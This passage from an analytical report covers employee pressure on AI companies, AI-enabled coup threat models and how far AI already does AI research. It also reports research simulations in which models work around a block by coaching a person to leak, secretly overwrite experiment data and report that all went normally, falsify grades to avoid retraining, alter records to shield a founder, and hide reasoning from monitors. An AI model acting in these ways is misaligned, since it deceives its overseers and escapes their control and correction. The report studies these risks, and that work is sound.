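Employees warned on OpenAI's Slack that the super PAC was hurting the company's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك"* (2026), which summarises messages that the news site Semafor published. At the end of September Brockman told the staff that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times obtained the message, and Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats* quotes a part in which he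 explained that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here".

This is unusually direct evidence, because Brockman himself named his colleagues as a reason for giving way. He may have had other reasons. Customers had been campaigning to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions since his donation to Trump's super PAC became public, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, credited progressives with making Leading the Future toxic. But bad publicity had not stopped Brockman in February, when he defended his donations in an interview.

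Brockman gave up very little. He had pledged his own money, so breaking the pledge saved him $25 million and cost OpenAI no revenue. He remained free to donate later, and he had already made his first gift to Leading the Future. In October the group was still spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given it $50 million.

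### Who moved OpenAI on state laws

OpenAI employees also told Curi that they had helped to move the company's lobbying from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. They cited an Illinois bill on transparency and a California bill on independent audits, which OpenAI backed at the last minute. The company replied that it had a lot of internal debate, but that its positions ultimately depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how quickly that was advancing.

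Lehane (2026) had given the same explanation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on 9 September, when he announced support for four California bills. He wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. The company had just released a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

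The timing fits this explanation better for California than for Illinois. OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois approach by mid-July, before it released Astra, although its leaders may already have known what the model could do. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes another motive. With Congress deadlocked, Lehane was pursuing what he called "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws that together serve as a national standard. A company that expects regulation anyway may prefer one set of rules to fifty.

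The dates in both states are consistent with staff pressure, since employees had confronted Lehane in May. But this explanation is hard to separate from the company's, because researchers see new capabilities first and some of them probably used what they saw to argue for regulation. Both explanations could therefore be true. Nobody has published the internal discussions that might show whether the leaders would have reached the same conclusion without the researchers.

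The four California bills also place a limited burden on OpenAI, since only one, on chatbots used by children, clearly puts new duties on its own products. Of the others, one sets rules for AI auditors, one requires companies that make synthetic genes to screen their orders, and one creates a process for approving independent organisations that can assess AI risks. All four had already passed the legislature when Lehane announced his support, so OpenAI could help only by encouraging the governor to sign them.

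The Illinois bill is better evidence of a real change because it requires outside audits of AI developers. The record in Massachusetts is disputed. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported independent audits in a bill under consideration there, while Bores accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory audits.

### Asking for a slower pace

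In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to slow AI development to a safer pace. Jasmine Wang, one of the researchers OpenAI later dismissed, counted 1,386 signers, including herself. In a post that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that they were 8 to 10 percent of all employees at the leading AI companies, which would put the total workforce at roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

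By September the leaders of two of these companies were calling for something similar. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay on pacing the frontier, and Lehane wrote that governments should agree on when development has to slow or stop. This went further than anything Google's leaders had offered their staff on military use. But the petition asked the government to act, so companies could agree with it without slowing down alone. In early September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a pause, saying China would not pause either. Later that month the administration accepted voluntary promises from six companies.

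The demand became harder for companies to accept in November, when it concerned their own unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some models had hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

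The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could still solve the problem, some wanted the companies to keep their most advanced models for internal use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profits first. This disagreement matters because a conditional pledge, for example, needs one demand that everyone can sign.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and pointed out that it had already delayed the start of training for a new model. Neither company promised to withhold a particular model or stop training. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reported that two Democrats in Congress had demanded action, and that one of them, Casar, said the public should hear from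 the employees directly. By early December there was no public sign that either company had cancelled a model because of the dispute.

Anthropic's objection to internal use also applies to takeovers. If a company stopped selling its best model but went on using it, its leaders would have a capability that nobody outside the company could examine. Employees who asked for the model to be withdrawn from sale to protect the public could make their leaders more powerful.

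### What researchers asked for

| Demand | Case | Known support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End or refuse a contract | Google and Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signers | Google did not renew it |
| | Google and the Israeli government, 2024 | Google fired 50 protesters | The contract continued |
| | Google and OpenAI on surveillance and autonomous weapons, 2026 | About 1,100 signers | Both companies signed contracts |
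| | Google on classified work, 2026 | More than 600 signers | Google signed |
| Stop a donation | Brockman's second gift, 2026 | No full count | He cancelled it |
| Change a policy position | OpenAI on state bills, 2026 | No count | OpenAI backed the bills, for disputed reasons |
| | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 1,386 signers | Some leaders agreed, but the government set no limits |
| Withhold a model or stop training | Anthropic and OpenAI, November 2026 | Unknown | No public decision by early December |

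None of these demands would have changed who could remove a company's leaders. This report therefore does not grade the cases, and researchers' success with Maven or Brockman is poor evidence that they could stop a faction from taking over. A leader who gives staff a vote on his dismissal may lose his job and the power to reverse that concession, while one who drops a donation keeps his job and can start donating again.

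Google DeepMind's staff came closer to asking for a change in control. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down a Facebook offer worth twice as much because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept an independent ethics board. Google agreed to one and promised that the military would never use DeepMind's technology. Lovely writes that the board met once, in 2015. Two years later the founders tried to break away, but they stayed after Google raised their pay and their staff's. The founders had won good terms before the sale but had no way to enforce them once Google owned the company.

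In spring 2026, DeepMind's British employees voted to join a union. They wanted an independent ethics body again, a commitment not to build technology whose main purpose is to harm people, and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. An ethics body that could overrule Google's executives would limit their control, though it could not dismiss them. The right to refuse could make collective action easier, because employees could turn down a project without risking their jobs and others could see them do it.

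The organisers also considered "research strikes", in which staff would keep making small updates to products such as Google's chatbot Gemini but hold back work that could improve them significantly. Managers can't easily tell a deliberate slowdown from an ordinary slow month in research, so the organisers planned for strikers to avoid detection, which would protect them from dismissal. But Google's leaders would give in only if they knew that a strike was slowing Gemini down and what would end it, so the union would have to announce the strike while hiding who was taking part.

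The venture capitalist in Brookings' essay suggested that AI researchers could ask to elect a member of their company's board, or to set up a works council, a group of elected employees whom managers must consult. A director elected by staff would hear of a change to the rules before it took effect, though one seat would not let staff dismiss a chief executive. Like the flood institute's engineers, researchers would have to ask early, but so far they have mostly used their power in disputes that had already started.

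In 2023 OpenAI's staff did help to change who sat on the board, but they did it in their leader's favour.

### Washington's complaint

Some officials in Washington think researchers already have too much influence. They told Curi that AI companies had become inconsistent, opposing a proposal at one point and supporting it at another. One source close to the administration said OpenAI was no longer a leader on policy because its researchers had "neutered" it. Any agreement its executives make with the government also has to satisfy scientists who took no part in the negotiations and can leave if they dislike the result. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner.

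This complaint would be stronger if researchers had prevented the government from getting something it needed. The Pentagon replaced Google with Palantir after Maven, and in 2026 it signed contracts with several companies despite the letters. The inconsistency also has other possible causes. Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to push for the opposite, which would look just as unreliable to a legislator. Some executives changed their minds because safety incidents and public opinion had made regulation look inevitable.

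The researchers are themselves a faction in the neutral sense of the word, since they organise inside their companies to direct them. Nobody elected them, and the most influential are among the best-paid employees in the world. Wang guesses that even the largest petition had the support of only about a tenth of the industry's workforce. The rest may have disagreed or been afraid to sign. But the researchers have not tried to take control of appointments or make themselves impossible to remove, and "Pacing the Frontier" asked an elected government to decide.

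People who want more pressure from staff reply that waiting for legislation is riskier. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on the subject, argues that AI is moving too fast for governments to keep up, and that pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He thinks it works partly because many people in these companies want to do the right thing, and partly because executives fear that staff will come to see them as the bad guys and leave. Lovely adds that companies usually abandon voluntary promises once keeping them hurts the company, so employees have to make sure that breaking them hurts it too. Even he doubts that staff can stop companies from pursuing what they want most, AI that can do AI research itself.

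Wiblin's main example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting privately. Under the draft, only the commerce secretary could ask for an order to stop a developer from training a dangerous model. The secretary would have to convince a single federal court that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work, and the order would expire after 45 days. States would lose most of their own powers over AI safety. Wiblin understands why Anthropic did not want to give a hostile administration much discretion, but he thinks states should keep the power to stop a model.

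After the draft leaked and critics attacked it, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, and the company said it would rewrite the part about the states. Wiblin was not satisfied, because the changes it described still would not let states halt training, and he asked Anthropic's employees to object. Most of them would have found it hard to object earlier, since the company had been circulating the draft privately.

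## What happens when AI systems do the staff's work

Executives at AI companies put up with petitions and tense meetings because they need the staff who organise them. Those staff are also building AI systems that could do their jobs. If they did, replacing a researcher would take almost no time instead of months, and a threat to resign would lose most of its force.

### A coup that needs almost nobody

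Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, extends this idea to the seizure of whole countries. It counts the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup. The argument has four steps.

1. Leaders have always needed many people's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers.
2. AI systems could eventually do the work of all these people.
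3. Whoever controls the systems could make them obey one person or a small group.
4. That group could then seize power and keep it without anyone else's help.

History supports the claim about cooperation. Kapp held the government buildings in Berlin but could not get ten million marks out of the central bank. Forethought adds that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

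The claim that AI could do the staff's work is a forecast about systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and that can also control robots. No such systems existed when the paper came out, but according to the paper, many researchers thought they could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. A coup might not need a fully automated army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough in the past if they could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

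Whether the AI systems would obey is the least certain step. Forethought expects people to press for systems that follow both the law and their leaders' instructions. But leaders have legitimate authority, so demanding that the systems obey them can sound reasonable. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when an order, the law and ordinary morality conflict, and people would have less time to work this out in a war.

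The last step matters most to a faction's early supporters. A ruler who no longer needed people could replace even the allies who had helped him take power. In Svolik's terms, he would be an established ruler almost at once, because his allies could no longer threaten him by withdrawing their support.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three developments that would make such a coup more likely. One is *singular loyalty*, in which AI systems openly obey an institution's leader. Suppose a company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers reply that these would hurt productivity. The system will later carry out legal but unethical instructions that the engineers might have refused.

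A system with a *secret loyalty* seems to serve its institution but works for someone else. An executive could tell his company's AI systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next model, which would then build it into its successor. An army might eventually buy a descendant that had inherited this loyalty. Forethought judged in 2025 that this would be very hard to do unnoticed, because it still took a lot of technical work by people. Researchers had trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover.

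*Exclusive access* means that a few people can use much stronger systems than anyone else. A company may have good reasons to keep a dangerous model from the public and most of its staff, but its chief executive could demand an exemption. He could then get better advice than his opponents, and give AI systems secret loyalties that auditors with weaker tools would miss.

These developments reinforce one another, since openly obedient AI systems could hide a loyalty in later ones. Forethought illustrates the developments with invented scenarios because there are no real cases to study.

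### Why researchers' leverage might go first

Lovely makes a similar argument about the people who build AI. If they automate their own work, he tells them, "your leverage goes away first, then ours". Companies could then use computer chips in place of their most expensive and least replaceable employees. He thinks staff power is near its peak, although he expects full automation of AI research to take longer than the most optimistic forecasts, which put it in 2026.

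Staff could lose much of their power before AI can do all of their work. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and AI takes over nine tenths of each one's work. If the company uses the time saved to produce ten times as much, it still needs all 100. If 30 of them walked out, it would lose 30 percent of a much larger output, so each researcher would have more leverage than before. But if the company needed only its old output, ten people could produce it, and 91 would have to leave before it fell short.

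A company racing its rivals wants as much output as it can get, which gives its researchers bargaining power. But an executive who secretly wants to change whom the next model obeys needs only the few people who could make the change or would notice it. Researchers could therefore keep winning disputes about contracts and donations after they had lost the ability to stop a takeover.

### How much of the work AI did in 2026

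Most of the available figures come from the companies themselves. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May.

In September Anthropic published an index of Claude's share of its research and development. The index runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without people. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" refers to AL4, where Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

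None of the work in Anthropic's index was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes AL5 as the level at which a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and then build, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to rate them.

People already saw very little of what these systems did. About 30,000 AI agents worked at any time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action, and another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reached a person.

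OpenAI has published less detail. In September it said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that they had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028.

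The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from this nonprofit spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought most of the acceleration came from AI. Human researchers were still in control, though, and mainly used AI as an assistant.

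The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Many of the tasks also had clear answers, unlike much real work. Outsiders can't easily check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted this drawback but said the details could show others how to go faster, according to *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

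Employees using the strongest internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive, but the models were improving only about twice as fast. The employees may have overestimated how much the model helped. Computing power or another bottleneck may also limit how much their extra output speeds up model improvement.

None of these figures measures how easily Anthropic or OpenAI could do without its researchers, because a company could double its pace and still need all of them.

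### What could preserve staff power

The tasks that remain for people may become more valuable. *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing, holds that when one part of a process gets faster, the slower parts limit the overall gain. This has already happened at Anthropic, where people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI agents there spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input (Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*).

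NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that Anthropic tripled in size in a year, while the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent. The company's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement than on specific technical skills. This may have given experienced researchers more leverage and beginners less.

In one of Anthropic's scenarios, summarised by The Decoder, people still set the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Each of the 100 would be very hard to replace, but a leader could much more easily choose 100 people loyal to him than 10,000.

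A few employees may also control access that everyone else needs, for example because they guard a model's files or approve changes to its training. The officials who held the keys to Russia's State Bank had this kind of power, but lost it as soon as the Bolsheviks threatened to arrest them. A chief executive can't arrest an engineer, but he can usually transfer her access rights to somebody else. Her access constrains him only if he can't do that alone.

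Outsiders also still matter, because AI companies depend on suppliers for chips, electricity and rented computers, and automating the research staff does not replace judges or attorneys general. But suppliers may take the leader's side, as Microsoft did with Sam Altman in 2023, and courts and regulators need to know that something is wrong before they can act. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic trained three models that it had not released when METR described them, so most outsiders could not judge what those models could do.

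Some future observations would help to decide between Lovely's forecast and these replies.

| What to watch | Suggests staff are keeping their power | Suggests they are losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior jobs | Companies go on competing for experienced researchers | Companies cut these jobs and progress continues |
| Departures | The loss of a team delays a model | Work continues at the same pace |
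| Anthropic's index | Almost no work reaches AL5 | Training and security work reaches AL5 |
| The strongest models | Many employees and outside evaluators can use them | Only a few executives can |
| Disputes with leaders | Leaders give up things they value | Leaders give up only things that cost them little |

At the end of 2026, the workforce was still growing and no work was at AL5, which suggested that researchers still had a lot of power. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months supported Lovely's view of where things were heading. Some experts had underestimated the pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

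### Claude and the overruled warning

AI systems that do the staff's work might also refuse to help a faction, as staff can. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes a simulation in which Claude did more than refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant called Atlas on a fictional Anthropic safety team, and a second AI system played all the human characters. Atlas's instructions included being honest and doing "the right thing, even when it's hard".

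The fictional company was about to announce that its new model could withstand a known method of getting round safeguards, even with 150 examples of bad behaviour in the prompt. Atlas found an older test in which the model had failed with 15. It told the head of evaluations, refused to help move the old results into a private archive, and raised the matter with the company's leadership. A leader replied that the leadership had reviewed the evidence and was confident in the result. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *This is AI out of control* (2026) revealed that this leader was a fictional version of Dario Amodei. Atlas said it respected the leadership's decision.

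The company then launched the model, the head of evaluations resigned, and the old results disappeared from the shared drive. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. Atlas also could not post in a channel shared with other companies. It then gave Jenny, a junior researcher, a link to the evidence. It told her that it was not asking her to be a whistleblower, but added that outside researchers were relying on the claim. When she asked for help, it drafted an innocent-looking question about the test, and she posted it in the shared channel.

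The researchers were searching for failures like this one, so it does not show how Claude usually behaves. They gave Atlas a history in which raising concerns had worked and let it see the outside channel, although they told the second AI system never to suggest a leak. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models. In nine of the 260 runs, the model itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission. Opus 4.5 never did so in its 20 runs, but the count does not include coaching a person to do it, which the researchers had no reliable way to score automatically.

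A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can set up such a scenario to produce a particular outcome. He also thought Anthropic had an incentive to present AI as very dangerous.

The simulation involved hiding a failed safety test rather than a takeover, but it shows one problem with relying on AI to stop a takeover. The company had blocked every outside route open to Atlas, so Atlas needed a person to post the message. If AI had replaced the whole team, Atlas could not have asked Jenny or any other employee on it.

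### Should AI refuse to help anyone seize power?

Forethought argues that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has historically been a crucial check on power. If AI systems that would follow such orders replace these people, the check disappears. Forethought therefore wants AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and those that do AI research to refuse to plant secret loyalties.

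The systems would have to refuse very reliably. In another of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, a company founder wanted help hiding a payment to himself. In 13 of 20 runs, the model GPT-5.5 altered records that could have been evidence against him, and it refused to help in at least one other. A leader who was refused could start another copy and ask again, and he would have thousands to try.

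Refusing is also much more limited than leaking. OpenAI's published rules tell its models to refuse illegal requests but not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". Anthropic's constitution likewise tells Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining a task over drastic action.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting AI systems report wrongdoing under set rules. A system would normally report to the company's compliance office first, but in urgent cases it could go directly to an independent auditor or a regulator. Someone would check the claim against the evidence before acting on it. These rules would partly answer a question that Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher on the simulations, asked about Atlas: "who is accountable for what Claude just did?"

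One objection is that whoever trains an AI system decides what it refuses. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that the producer can monitor and change both a system's behaviour and its inner workings. The blogger Bayesian Investor adds that if a company's AI systems protested, the company could restore them from backups. It would probably also train later models to be more subservient. When Elliot Richardson refused to dismiss Archibald Cox, Nixon had to find another official, whereas an AI company could retrain the system that refused. But it might need other people or AI systems to do the retraining, and they could refuse too.

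AI disobedience is also dangerous in itself. In a different simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on another model. It interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one of the secret cases, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally.

Claude models also gave false grades to protect behaviour they treated as right. When the prompt said that a truthful grade would train future models not to refuse certain requests, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade in 85.6 percent of cases. When the prompt said that a wrong grade would have that effect instead, it gave the wrong grade in 16.7 percent of cases. This is a problem for any company that uses AI to check other AI. A system that resists correction whenever it believes it is right could also become impossible to remove.

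The system would also have to recognise a takeover. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors and Altman's supporters could each have described the other side as the faction, and a model given only one side's account might have helped the wrong people. It would be safer to have a narrower rule under which the system refuses to plant hidden loyalties, falsify votes or delete records of its own actions, because neither side in an honest dispute needs help with these.

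### Rules, audits and shared access

Forethought has a proposal for each of the three risk factors it identifies. It says companies should publish rules on whom their AI systems obey and what those systems refuse to do, so that employees and outsiders can compare the rules with the systems' behaviour. To find secret loyalties, it recommends that auditors examine the models and the data and code used to train them. It also recommends that companies give several independent groups access to their strongest systems and have security rules that bind senior executives.

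These measures also have risks and gaps. Sharing a dangerous model gives more people the chance to misuse or steal it, which is why companies restrict access. Auditors might miss a hidden loyalty if the company's systems are much stronger than theirs.

The authors concede that a leader could also abolish many of the safeguards on his way to power. But they argue that he can't remove government oversight by himself, and that other safeguards are harder to remove once they work well and people understand the reasons for them. They also think some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity.

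Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators would not owe their jobs to the chief executive, and he could not replace them with an obedient AI system without anyone noticing. But they might not be able to publish what they found. For METR's own assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, though METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence.
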